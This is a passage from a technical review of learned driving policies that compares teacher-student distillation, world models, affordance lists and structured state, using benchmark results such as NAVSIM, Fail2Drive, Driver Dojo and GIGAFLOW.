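Here h is a penalty for a serious event such as a collision, d is 1 if such an event has ended the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores q, each between 0 and 1, measure safety, obedience to traffic rules and comfort. The formula multiplies them, so the teacher can't make up for dangerous driving by being comfortable. Six scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.53, and a single score of 0 makes the product 0.

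Training ran in 196,608 simulated worlds at once and took about 21 hours on 96 processors. On nuPlan's closed-loop tests, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human driver's path in all six settings. In three of them, the other cars reacted, which put a fixed replay at a disadvantage. In the other three, where traffic also followed its recording, the teacher led by 0.5 to 4 points.

To train the student, the Xiaomi team starts the teacher from the recorded state of each scene and lets it drive for four seconds. The student receives the camera images from the same moment and proposes 64 paths. Its training loss is

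loss = min over m of distance(path m, teacher's path)

so each example adjusts only the closest of the 64. Different paths can then specialise, for example in passing an obstacle on the left or waiting behind it. A separate part of the network learns to predict each path's benchmark score and selects the best.

With small encoders, a student that learned from human driving scored 93.9 on NAVSIM, and one that learned from the teacher's paths scored 93.6. The teacher-trained student's score rose to 94.4 when the team gave the teacher several different goals in each scene. The teacher could then demonstrate turns that the human driver did not make, which a recording cannot show. Dian Chen and colleagues also got their largest gain from this advantage in 2019.

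### How much DriveZero's scores show

With its large encoder, DriveZero scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 after training on 237,000 additional simulated scenes. NAVSIM scores a planned path over four seconds and is not a closed-loop test. *DriveZero* reports that its student scored 99.0 for avoiding collisions, below the human drivers' perfect score. The student matched the humans' overall score mainly by making faster progress, scoring 93.1 on that component to their 87.5. Its path selector had also trained on the components of the NAVSIM score, which the human drivers were not trying to maximise.

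HUGSIM is a harder test, and the student was tested on it without being adapted to the new scenes. It scored 39.4 on average, or 46.6 with the additional training scenes. DrivoR scored 38.1 when trained on human driving with the same additional scenes. An unknown share of this lead comes from the encoder, because DriveZero's main results use a much larger encoder than the Gigapixel student does.

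DriveZero's student trained only on recorded scenes, yet it scored slightly higher than Gigapixel's, even without the additional scenes. This seems to contradict Gigapixel's finding that a student should train on its own drives, but the two systems also differ in their encoders, teachers and goals. Rowe and colleagues changed only the training method between versions of one planner, so their comparison is better evidence about practice on the student's own drives. DriveZero's result suggests that a stronger encoder and more varied goals can make up for some of what a student loses without that practice.

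The Xiaomi team has also driven real cars in traffic, including on a crowded city road. The teacher controlled these cars, not the camera student. Conventional perception software gave the teacher its lists of road users and lanes, and the teacher had been trained partly on recordings of that software's imperfect output. The team describes this as a demonstration and gives no figures for distance or interventions.

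### World models: Think2Drive and Raw2Drive

A *world model* is a network that learns to predict the results of actions. It compresses each observation into a short internal state, then predicts the next internal state and the reward for any action. A policy can practise on these predictions instead of in the simulator. According to *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), the compression is meant to let the policy explore more efficiently than it could with full images. Because each prediction builds on the last, errors accumulate over a long imagined drive.

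Think2Drive applies this method to simulator state, choosing among 30 combinations of steering, throttle and brake. Jaeger and colleagues identify its algorithm as DreamerV3, a general method for learning inside a world model. *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), a survey, describes Think2Drive as reaching expert level in CARLA, but two later teams could not reproduce that result. The survey also calls dependence on simulation a significant limitation of such methods. Think2Drive can't drive from cameras, but a system of this kind can act as a teacher.

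Raw2Drive, which several of the same researchers presented in 2025, trains one world model on simulator state and another on raw sensor data. According to Han and colleagues, the method aligns the two models and uses them to guide a policy that receives only sensor data. The alignment gives the sensor-based model a target for its internal state at each moment, which reward alone does not provide.

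The students in Gigapixel and DriveZero copy a teacher's paths, while Raw2Drive's policy still learns by reinforcement learning and could in principle find behaviour that suits its own sensors. Its results are weaker, however. Raw2Drive's success rate on Bench2Drive was 50.2 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for Han and colleagues' world model, which receives only camera images but whose training also used annotated trajectories.

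### When the teacher can see more than the student

A teacher with access to the simulator's state can brake for a child behind a parked van. The student's camera shows only the van, so the student has no way to tell this situation from one without a child. If training minimises the squared difference between their actions, the best possible student outputs

π_student(o) = average of π_teacher(S) over all states S that produce the observation o

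Suppose there is a child behind one van in every hundred. The teacher brakes fully for that van and not for the others, so the student learns to apply 1 per cent of full braking at every van. If training minimises the absolute difference instead, as it does for Gigapixel's single-path student, the best output is the median, which is no braking. Neither more data nor training on the student's own drives changes either result.

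A careful human driver would slow down a little at every van in case a child is behind it. The teacher never does this, because the simulator state it receives always shows whether a child is there. Giving the teacher more information can therefore make it a worse example for a student that drives from sensors.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. Their teacher follows hand-written rules rather than learning from reward, so they could change what it responds to without retraining it. They made it ignore road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view and allow for the student's uncertainty about what is in view. The revised teacher slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes when a visible hazard is close instead of relying on exact speeds, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across their path.

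They then trained the same student network on equal amounts of driving from each teacher. The student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on 36 long CARLA routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on the short Bench2Drive routes. Both teachers scored 73 on the long routes, so the student improved because it could follow the demonstrations, not because the teacher drove better.

The student can also lack information about the route. Roach's bird's-eye image shows the teacher the planned route, but its student on the NoCrash benchmark at first computed its features from only a camera image and its speed. It used the turn command only to select an output. Its features could not match the teacher's because they were computed without any information about where the car was going. Training the student to match them made it drive worse until Zhang and colleagues included the turn command when computing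 the features. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in their student, which steered straight towards the next point on its route even when an obstacle was in the way. Changing how the network used that point, and adding the points before and after it, raised the score on long routes from 34.1 to 42.1.

With more data, more sensors and these changes, their best student scored 62 on the long routes. A camera-only version succeeded on 79.5 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes, far more than Raw2Drive. But both tests use towns from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the best student in a large town withheld from training, on routes averaging 12 km. It scored 4.0, while the original rule-based teacher scored 58.5. A student that had trained in that town scored only 14.7, so unfamiliar streets explain only part of the gap. The rest comes partly from the difficulty of perception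 and of copying a teacher that has better information.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their changes would help with a teacher trained by reward, but there is reason to expect that they would. If the simulator hid the child from such a teacher until a camera could see it, the teacher would sometimes hit the child and lose reward, and could learn to slow down near parked vans. The student could then imitate that caution.

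### What the teacher's description omits

A teacher can also have too little information. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Gigapixel's scenes leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. The student's cameras can record a mattress in the road, but the teacher drives straight on because its state doesn't include the mattress.

Gigapixel's last training stage could make this worse. The perception part of the network learns to produce the same features from a photograph as from a rendering of the same scene. If the recorded scene description omits the mattress, the rendering shows an empty road, and training pushes the network to treat the photograph as if it showed an empty road too.

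DriveZero's encoder avoids this problem because its features come from models trained on many kinds of object. *DriveZero* shows two example scenes in which these features separate unusual obstacles from the road surface more clearly than those of a standard vision model. But the planner still learns its paths from a teacher that receives only a list of road users and map elements. If an obstacle is missing from that list, the encoder's features can still show it, but the teacher's paths don't train the planner to avoid it.

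A recording of a human driver who steered around the mattress would contain the right response, even if nobody had thought to include mattresses in the scene description. Both systems were trained without human paths as targets, to show what reinforcement learning can achieve without them. Rowe and colleagues expect the most capable systems for real roads to use both reinforcement learning and human paths.

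## What a short list of affordances leaves out

An agent that receives a fixed list has to drive without whatever its designer left off, such as the mattress missing from Gigapixel's scene description. Guan and colleagues raise this objection to conventional driving systems, whose planners may work from descriptions that omit part of what the sensors recorded. Supporters of affordances reply that most of the omitted detail has no bearing on driving. The two sides disagree about whether a list can cover events that nobody anticipated when writing it.

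### When a condensed description is sufficient

In the theory of *state abstraction*, a description is a function φ that maps the full state s of the world to a shorter form φ(s). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), a policy that receives only the description has to treat the two states alike.

A description is sufficient for optimal driving if merged states always share a best action. In symbols, every description z needs an action a such that

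Q*(s, a) = max over b of Q*(s, b), for every state s with φ(s) = z

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and driving optimally afterwards. Two streets that differ only in their shopfronts can share a description without making the agent drive worse, because the shopfronts don't change the best action.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares this condition with several stricter ones. One requires merged states to have the same Q* for every action. The strictest, *bisimulation*, requires merged states to have the same reward for each action and the same probability that the action leads next to each group of merged states.

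The stricter conditions matter because a list can contain enough information for a good policy and still be hard to learn from. Suppose a junction has two exits onto clear roads with identical affordances, but one road ends in a traffic jam. The best action on either road is to drive on, so merging them into one state satisfies the weakest condition. But Q-learning updates its estimates using the estimated value of the next state. It gives both roads the same value, so it cannot learn which exit to take. Li, Walsh and Littman proved that Q-learning finds the best policy when merged states agree on Q*, but can fail when they agree only on the best action.

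Real lists satisfy these conditions only approximately. Suppose that, for every action, the Q* values of merged states differ by at most ε. For each group, pick the action that is best in one of its states. In any other state of the group, that action may be worth up to ε less, and a rival action up to ε more, so the choice costs at most 2ε. Adding up this cost over all future steps, with discounting, gives

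loss in return ≤ 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε / (1 − γ)

With a γ of 0.99, the loss is at most 200ε. If ε is 0.05, the agent could lose up to 10 points, the penalty for a crash in Driver Dojo. This is the worst case, and small omissions usually lead to much smaller losses. But if the list omits a pedestrian in the road, the value of driving on differs between the merged states by at least the 10-point crash penalty. An ε of 10 raises the bound to 2,000 points, far more than the agent could earn, so it puts no useful limit on the loss.

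Whether a list of affordances is sufficient also depends on which states occur. On the training roads, all the states that share a description may have the same best action. A new road can then add a state that fits the same description but needs a different action. The agent gets no warning, because it has seen that description many times. An encoder trained on raw sensors can fail in the same way, because it also maps different states to the same features.

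### A child between parked cars

The six affordances of Sauer and colleagues can have the same values in two scenes that call for different actions. In both scenes, a car is centred and parallel to the road on a street with a 30 km/h limit, and the affordances register no hazard, no red light and no vehicle ahead within 50 metres. In the first, the pavement is empty and the car should drive on. In the second, the car should slow down because a child, whose head and shoulders are visible above a bonnet, is about to step out from between two parked cars. The hazard signal does not register the child because it covers only a strip extending 2 metres to either side of the car's centre.

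An agent with this list must respond the same way to both scenes. Suppose hitting the child is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, so slowing is worthwhile when the chance of a child stepping out exceeds 1 in 1,000. If a child steps out at 1 in 10,000 clear lanes on the training roads, the agent does best to drive on every time. For the visible child the chance might be 1 in 20, which is 50 times the threshold, but the agent cannot distinguish that scene from the others. Outside a school the average might be 1 in 200. The agent should then slow at every clear lane, but it would receive the same six values as before and drive on.

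*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner that receives a much longer list, with the true positions of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in CARLA. The list deliberately leaves out pedestrians who are standing still. In CARLA's test scenarios, a pedestrian starts to cross when the car comes close enough, so a planner that waited for a standing pedestrian would wait forever. Leaving out standing pedestrians solves that problem in the simulator, but on a real street the planner would not receive a standing child's position until the child moved.

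### An obstacle indicator with a 15-metre range

The range of an indicator can also make a list insufficient. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* describes an agent whose obstacle indicator covers 15 metres and gives the same value for an obstacle at 16 metres as for an empty road. The distance needed to stop is

stopping distance = v² / 2a + v × delay

where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. The first term is the braking distance and the second is how far the car travels before it starts to brake. At 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second), braking at 7 m/s² takes about 2.2 metres, so an obstacle at 16 metres needs no response yet. That agent's top speed was 20 km/h, and for stationary obstacles the range was ample.

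At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the braking distance is 13.8 metres, which leaves 1.2 of the 15 metres to spare. The car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a delay that long uses up the margin. With a half-second delay, the car could stop within 15 metres only at about 41 km/h or less. If a slippery road cut the deceleration to 4 m/s², braking from 50 km/h would take 24 metres even without a delay.

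The Carnegie Mellon group believed that their list contained all the information the task required, and at 20 km/h this indicator's range supports that belief. The same indicator is insufficient when the car is allowed to drive faster or the road is wet. Conditional Affordance Learning has a similar limit. Its hazard signal extends 8.2 metres, and a car braking at 7 m/s² without delay can stop within that distance from at most 39 km/h.

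### Extending the list

A designer who notices either problem can fix it by extending the indicator to 50 metres or adding an entry for people near the kerb. The designer can also choose quantities that cover many cases, such as the length of clear road ahead, which applies whether the obstacle is a deer, a mattress or a stack of hay bales.

Adding entries has drawbacks, however. In one CARLA scenario, oncoming vehicles drift into the car's lane on a road with a fence along its right side. The rule-based driver that PlanT 2.0 learned from allows for the fence and moves over less. PlanT 2.0's input does not include fences, so it moves over too far and repeatedly hits them. Gerstenecker and colleagues explain that listing such details takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of objects because the network compares each one with every other. The planner also receives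 a small picture of the road, but its pixels, each covering half a metre, are too coarse to show a fence accurately. In a real car, the perception system would also have to detect each added item reliably.

The simulator's state contains enough information to handle many unusual events. For the *Fail2Drive* benchmark, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the same rule-based driver to cover their new scenarios, and it succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the altered routes, compared with 97.0 per cent of the unaltered ones. But they already knew the scenarios when they wrote the additional rules, so the result shows that a description can be extended once someone has identified the gap, not that a designer would have found it in advance.

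### Shortcuts and causal confusion

Supporters of affordances also argue that leaving out appearance protects a policy against *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a pattern that holds in training but has no necessary connection to the right action.

A description that omits appearance can still contain false cues. PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images, but it learned to recognise roadworks by their traffic cones. In one *Fail2Drive* scenario, its score dropped from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained in the lane. It also swerved around a mailbox that was not in its path, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, had learned to rely on the main sign instead, and its score fell from 33 on normal roadworks to 0 when that sign was missing.

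A yes-or-no entry for whether the lane is blocked would prevent the policy from relying on cones, because the policy would never see them. But a network that predicts that entry from images could still learn to rely on cones, so the protection is complete only for oracle affordances.

*Causal confusion* is a related fault, in which a policy learns to act on something that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. The rule-based driver that produced PlanT 2.0's training data steers out of its lane to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear. In the data, a car already at an angle to its lane therefore always has a clear road. When Gerstenecker and colleagues manually rotated the car with traffic approaching, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at about 10 to 15 degrees. The planner used the car's heading as a sign that the road was clear, even though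 its input included the oncoming cars.

The same researchers left the car's current speed out of the input because adding it made driving worse, which they attribute to causal confusion. This supports the argument for short lists, but the planner still needed the speed to work out braking distance. When the researchers raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner seemed to use the limit as a substitute for the car's speed and so to plan for a longer braking distance.

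These examples come from imitation learning. Reinforcement learning can correct some false cues because the agent experiences the results of relying on them. An agent that treated its own angle as proof that the road was clear would sometimes pull out in front of traffic and lose reward. But reinforcement learning cannot correct a pattern that holds throughout training. If every blocked lane in the simulator had cones, an agent that avoided only cones would earn full reward.

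Agents trained by reinforcement learning on structured state learn such regularities. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that policies trained only against copies of themselves overfitted to those copies' behaviour.

### Having the information and using it

Raw sensor data often contains cues that a short list of affordances omits. A camera can record a child between parked cars, and lidar can detect a hay bale that no list includes. But the agent benefits only if training makes it respond to these cues, and several recent results suggest that training often fails to do so.

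*ExceptionDrive* (2026) edits hazards into the camera views that a planner receives and compares its planned paths before and after. Of the seven planners tested, the best met the safety requirement for the hazard in 21 per cent of cases and the worst in 5 per cent. The planner whose path changed most was not the safest, so some planners reacted to the edit, but not correctly. The test scores planned paths and does not let the car drive on, so it cannot show whether a planner would have corrected itself a moment later.

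An agent may also ignore its camera when an easier input is available. *LaWanle* (2026) describes a camera-based policy that received extra training in recovering from being pushed off its line at junctions. It then completed 23 of 27 turns that included such a push, compared with 14 for a policy trained for just as long without the extra examples. But it had learned to steer back towards the planned route in its input rather than the lane in the image. In another simulator, where the supplied route lay metres away from the lane at corners, it completed only 2 of 12 turns that it had driven cleanly before the extra training. With an accurate route, it completed 11.

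Randomly shifting the route during training made the policy depend on it less. The shifts did not clearly improve turning compared with equally long training on the old data, so removing a shortcut does not guarantee that the network learns to use the right cue.

Common tests may not reveal how little an agent uses its camera. *Driving on Memory* (2026) presents a version of the DrivoR planner that drives without camera images. On HUGSIM, this version scored 32.2 per cent, compared with 36.4 per cent for the version with cameras. The gap was much larger in another closed-loop simulator.

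In reinforcement learning, using the information must also affect the agent's reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, traced some of their agents' failures to a reward that gave no incentive to stop at stop signs.

### Fail2Drive's unfamiliar events

*Fail2Drive* tests the disagreement most directly, because its rules forbid training on its 17 new kinds of scenario. It compares PlanT 2.0, which receives structured state, with models that use sensors. On the unaltered routes, PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned models, at 85.0 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for TransFuser++. On the altered routes, PlanT 2.0 fell to 58.0 per cent and TransFuser++ to 61.1 per cent. The two other strong sensor models, SimLingo and HiP-AD, scored 55.0 and 56.7 per cent. PlanT 2.0 therefore lost its lead but did not fall clearly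 behind, since its 3-point deficit to TransFuser++ amounts to about nine drives in 300.

The results differ more by type of event. The scores in the table, out of 100, combine driving score and success rate on the altered routes.

| What the event requires | PlanT 2.0 (true state) | TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | SimLingo (one camera) | HiP-AD (six cameras) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing for something that looks unfamiliar | 86.6 | 77.0 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
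| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | 36.2 | 40.4 | 45.9 | 40.8 |
| Unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | 36.7 | 47.2 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | 82.9 | 93.7 | 86.8 | 82.3 |

Structured state helped most on routes where only the appearance changed, such as those that replace a pedestrian with an animal. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded correctly more often to deer and zebras, whose upright legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. PlanT 2.0 receives positions and sizes instead of images, so an animal's appearance could not mislead it in this way.

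PlanT 2.0 did worse when the right response was unfamiliar. In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0's score was 69.5 per cent lower than on the unaltered route, the largest drop of the four, although it received the true positions of the objects. The training data had contained only obstacles that a car could drive around. TransFuser++'s score fell by 26.7 per cent. In one failure, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

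Models that use raw sensors did not reliably handle unlisted objects either. When unfamiliar objects partly blocked the road, TransFuser++ scored 23 and the other three models about 12, although the objects were plainly visible in the images and the lidar data. When a large wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a street printed on it, all four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. The photograph might deceive a camera, but TransFuser++ also uses lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it, and it still drove into the wall.

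These results are only indirect evidence about affordances and reinforcement learning, because all four models learned by imitation and PlanT 2.0's list is much longer than six or thirteen numbers. A shorter list would omit at least as much, but a well-chosen entry for clear road might have prevented some of PlanT 2.0's mistakes with cones and blocked roads.

### Newer results on unfamiliar events

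Sensor-based driving has since improved. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BridgeDrive, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, succeeded on 85.0 per cent of *Fail2Drive* routes, averaged over the unaltered and altered halves. Even if it succeeded on every unaltered route, its success rate on the altered ones was at least 70 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for PlanT 2.0. BridgeDrive also differs from PlanT 2.0 in its planner and training, so its lead may not come from the sensors.

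Huang and colleagues also tested how much hand-designed quantities help with events their designers had not seen. They left existing driving models unchanged and added a set of driving skills, with a small vision-language model to help decide when each skill applies. The skill for passing an obstacle uses the obstacle's size and the free road around it, so it needs no separate rule for each kind of object. Before the researchers changed anything based on *Fail2Drive*, the skills raised the average success rate of the AutoMoT model from 64.0 to 82.0 per cent, and that of SimLingo from 67.2 to 80.0 per cent.

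After revisions to the system based on its failures on the benchmark, the rates rose to 89.0 and 92.0 per cent. In both cases the larger gain came before the revisions, which suggests that well-chosen geometric quantities can cover events that nobody listed. SimLingo's gain is harder to interpret because the added system also gave it lidar, which it had not used before.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) adds a front camera to five planners that already receive the simulator's true state. The camera could supply anything important that the state leaves out. In CARLA, four of the five planners did slightly worse with the camera, and the fifth gained less than half a point. On NAVSIM, which uses real photographs but is not a closed-loop test, three of the five improved, by between 0.9 and 6.9 points. A structured description may omit more useful detail on real streets than in CARLA, whose standard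 scenarios reuse a small set of objects that a list can cover. The benefit also depends on whether a planner can use the images, since two planners did worse with the camera on NAVSIM.

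## New road layouts and traffic: which inputs carry over

*Fail2Drive* compares planners that differ in their networks and training as well as their inputs, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of the input. Two reinforcement-learning studies come closer to isolating it by keeping the learning algorithm fixed and changing what the agent receives. Other experiments keep the kind of input fixed and vary how many roads and drivers the agent encounters in training.

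### Three inputs for one algorithm

In *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving*, Agarwal, Arora and Schneider of Carnegie Mellon compare three agents in CARLA. All three receive the next five points on the route, the car's distance from that route, its speed, its last steering command, the distance to the destination, and the state and distance of the nearest traffic light. They differ only in what they receive about other vehicles:

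- Agent A receives the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, if it is within 15 metres.
- Agent I receives features that a network extracts from segmented bird's-eye pictures.
- Agent A+I receives both.

The pictures come from a virtual camera 18 metres above the road, pointing straight down at a spot 13 metres ahead of the car. Its 90-degree field of view covers a square of road about 36 metres across and reaches about 31 metres ahead of the car. Agent I therefore has information that agent A lacks about vehicles to the side and vehicles beyond 15 metres.

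An autoencoder learns these features by compressing and rebuilding three successive pictures, not from reward, and it keeps training on that task while the policy learns. Toromanoff and colleagues had rejected autoencoders because they can lose the colour of a traffic light, but here every agent receives the light's state as a separate input.

All three agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, and output a steering command and a target speed of up to 20 km/h. They trained among 70 to 150 other vehicles with this reward:

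reward = speed − distance from the route − (250 × speed + 250, if the car hits something or runs a red light)

The penalty grows with speed, so an agent that cannot avoid a collision still loses less by braking first.

Agent A learned the task in about 6 million steps. Agents I and A+I took almost 12 million, with agent I the slower of the two. Agent A+I receives all of A's inputs, so it did not need the extra features, but they still slowed its learning.

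The table gives the percentage of NoCrash drives that each agent completed, averaged over three training runs. Town 1 was the training town.

| Traffic | A, Town 1 | A, Town 2 | I, Town 1 | I, Town 2 | A+I, Town 1 | A+I, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100 | 100 | 94 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | 98 | 98 | 90 | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Dense | 95 | 91 | 89 | 79 | 94 | 89 |

### How much the Carnegie Mellon gaps show

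In dense traffic, the generalisation gap was 4 points for A, 10 for I and 5 for A+I, which favours explicit affordances. This pattern did not hold in regular traffic, where A had no gap and the two agents that used images did 6 points better in the new town than in their training town.

Even in dense traffic, the difference between the two gaps is uncertain. The standard deviations of the four scores for A and I are 2, 1, 4 and 3 points. If the scores are independent, the 6-point difference between the gaps has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1² + 4² + 3²), or about 5.5 points. Agent A's lead over I in the new town, 91 to 79 per cent, is much clearer.

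All three agents, however, failed a little less than twice as often in the new town. From Town 1 to Town 2, the failure rate in dense traffic rose from 5 to 9 per cent for agent A, from 11 to 21 per cent for I, and from 6 to 11 per cent for A+I. Agent I may simply have been a weaker driver everywhere, which would explain why its failure rate rose by more percentage points where driving was harder.

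Town 2 seems to be harder than Town 1 in dense traffic, whether or not an agent has trained there. CARLA's hand-written autopilot, which does not learn from either town, completed 86 per cent of drives in dense traffic in Town 1 and 60 per cent in Town 2. Part of each agent's gap between the towns is therefore probably due to Town 2 being harder rather than unfamiliar.

Most of agent A's additional failures were collisions with vehicles, which ended 0.6 per cent of its drives in dense traffic in Town 1 and 3.7 per cent in Town 2. Its obstacle indicator covers only the vehicle ahead, so the agent might have missed cars crossing at junctions. But Agarwal and colleagues do not separate the collisions by direction, and other explanations are possible.

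The experiment also tests only part of the agents' perception. The three variants differed only in how nearby vehicles were described to them. Every variant received the traffic light as explicit numbers and the route as a list of points, so a bend in Town 2 reached agent I in the same form as it reached agent A. All the inputs came from the simulator without errors, there were no pedestrians because of limitations in that version of CARLA, and the test used only the training weather.

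The researchers also compared their agents with published results for camera-based systems, including Toromanoff and colleagues' implicit affordances, which had completed 42 per cent of dense drives in Town 2. Agent A scored much higher, but those systems had to interpret images and avoid pedestrians, so the gap is weak evidence of the value of affordances. The comparison among the three variants is fairer. Its result went against the researchers' preference for agent I, which they described as their eventual goal because it needs less hand-engineering.

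### Driver Dojo: a list of numbers or a picture

Rietsch and colleagues made a similar comparison when they introduced Driver Dojo. One agent received a vector of numbers describing its own state, the states of vehicles within a fixed radius, the distance to the road edges along a set of rays, and its route. This vector is structured state and is much longer than an affordance list. Another agent received a simplified bird's-eye drawing of the scene. Both learned by proximal policy optimisation on 1,000 generated scenarios. They chose a lane and a speed, and a conventional controller steered.

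The vector agent earned clearly more reward than the picture agent. Rietsch and colleagues suggest that the picture agent needed longer training because it had to learn its features from reward. Agent I in the Carnegie Mellon study did not have to do this, which may be why its disadvantage was smaller.

A third agent in the same experiment received the vector but controlled the steering wheel and pedals directly, with continuous values. It did about as badly as the picture agent, although it also had to handle a more realistic model of the car's motion. When it chose from five settings for each control, it did better than all the others. The form of the agent's output therefore affected the result about as much as the form of its input.

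Both the vector and the picture came from the simulator's true state. None of these agents trained on camera images, so the experiments did not test the researchers' conjecture about raw sensors.

### A hundred layouts or ten thousand

Driver Dojo's other main experiment tested whether agents generalise better after training on more layouts. Rietsch and colleagues used three algorithms to train agents on either 100 or 10,000 generated scenarios, then tested them on unseen ones. Two of the algorithms, DQN and FQF, learn to estimate the value of each action, while the third, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjusts the policy directly. The table gives the percentage of test drives completed.

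| Algorithm and training set | Intersection | Roundabout | Highway entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 100 | 59.1 | 38.0 | 83.1 |
| DQN, 10,000 | 34.9 | 37.6 | 46.5 |
| PPO, 100 | 56.1 | 43.6 | 75.1 |
| PPO, 10,000 | 43.6 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| FQF, 100 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 29.9 |
| FQF, 10,000 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 31.8 |

The agent with 10,000 layouts did worse in seven of the nine comparisons. DQN lost the most, and its crash rate at intersections rose from 21 to 54 per cent. FQF improved in the other two comparisons, gaining 9 points at roundabouts and 2 at highway entries.

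These results come from two training runs per agent, so the smaller differences could be chance. The published table lists the same roundabout crash rate, 33.71 per cent, for DQN and PPO after 10,000 layouts, which may be a copying error.

Training was also very short. Each agent trained for a million steps of 0.2 seconds, or about 56 hours of driving. That averages 10,000 steps (33 minutes) per layout with 100 layouts, but only 100 steps (20 seconds) per layout with 10,000, which may not be enough time to get through a roundabout once.

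Rietsch and colleagues suggest that their networks may have been too small for so many different roads, and that the variety made training updates resemble noise. The completion rates all come from unseen layouts, so we cannot tell whether the agents trained on 10,000 layouts had learned to drive even on those. If they had not, the problem was slow learning rather than poor generalisation.

### Why more layouts helped elsewhere

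Training on more layouts usually helps agents handle new ones, if training lasts long enough. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. The agents received 64 by 64 pixel images and learned their features from reward. The researchers trained them on 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones.

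Agents that trained on few levels did well on those levels and much worse on others. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

In *MetaDrive* (2021), a driving simulator that builds roads from blocks such as junctions and roundabouts, agents also generalised better after training on a larger and more varied set of scenarios. This held in tests on both generated roads and scenes imported from real recordings. The difference between games and driving therefore does not fully explain why the Procgen and Driver Dojo results differ.

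Training length is a more likely cause. The Procgen agents trained for 200 million steps, 200 times as many as Driver Dojo's. With 10,000 levels, that is 20,000 steps per level, twice what Driver Dojo's agents had per layout even when they trained on only 100 layouts.

Noisy updates may have contributed too. When Cobbe and colleagues tried Rainbow, an algorithm related to DQN, it at first learned almost nothing on the varied levels, but it improved greatly once they averaged its updates over eight copies running in parallel. This is consistent with the explanation Rietsch and colleagues gave for their own results.

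Network design could also explain why Driver Dojo's picture agent did badly. It used a small convolutional network designed for Atari games. Cobbe and colleagues found that this design almost completely failed to train on Procgen, while larger networks of another design learned faster and generalised better. A bird's-eye picture might have done much better in Driver Dojo with a different encoder.

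Results on Procgen give some support for learned features, since encoders trained only by reward worked on unfamiliar levels after training on enough different ones. But the test levels use the same graphics as the training levels, so the experiment resembles driving through a new street plan with familiar cars, buildings and weather.

Good scores on a fixed set of roads can be misleading. In another test, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play game levels in a fixed order, moving to the next only after completing the last. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores when the order became random showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

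### GIGAFLOW: a trillion steps on eight maps

The largest experiment of this kind used structured state. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe GIGAFLOW, the Apple project from which Rowe and colleagues took their self-play method. Its policy receives lists of numbers:

- the car's own speed, size, steering and acceleration limits, with its distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane
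- up to 80 points along nearby lanes, each with its distance to the destination
- up to 80 points along the edges of the road
- stop lines and traffic lights
- the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users

The first entry includes two of Sauer and colleagues' affordances, so the input combines affordances with a fuller description of the scene.

Training covered a trillion steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving. It took less than ten days on eight data-centre processors. The researchers estimate that training cost under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the whole run.

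The roads were less varied than these totals suggest. Training used eight CARLA maps totalling 136 km of road, which the researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored to make 128 versions. But each map contains many junctions, and each car has a random start and destination. A Driver Dojo layout usually contains just one junction or stretch of highway, so the number of maps is a poor way to compare the two.

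Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put most of the variety into the traffic. As in Gigapixel, every car had its own reward weights, and the cars differed in size and responsiveness. Up to 5 per cent occasionally could not detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply for no reason. Traffic lights changed at random intervals, and some did not work. This variety may explain why GIGAFLOW coped with unfamiliar drivers, whereas Distelzweig and colleagues found that policies trained against copies of themselves overfitted to those copies.

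### GIGAFLOW on unfamiliar maps

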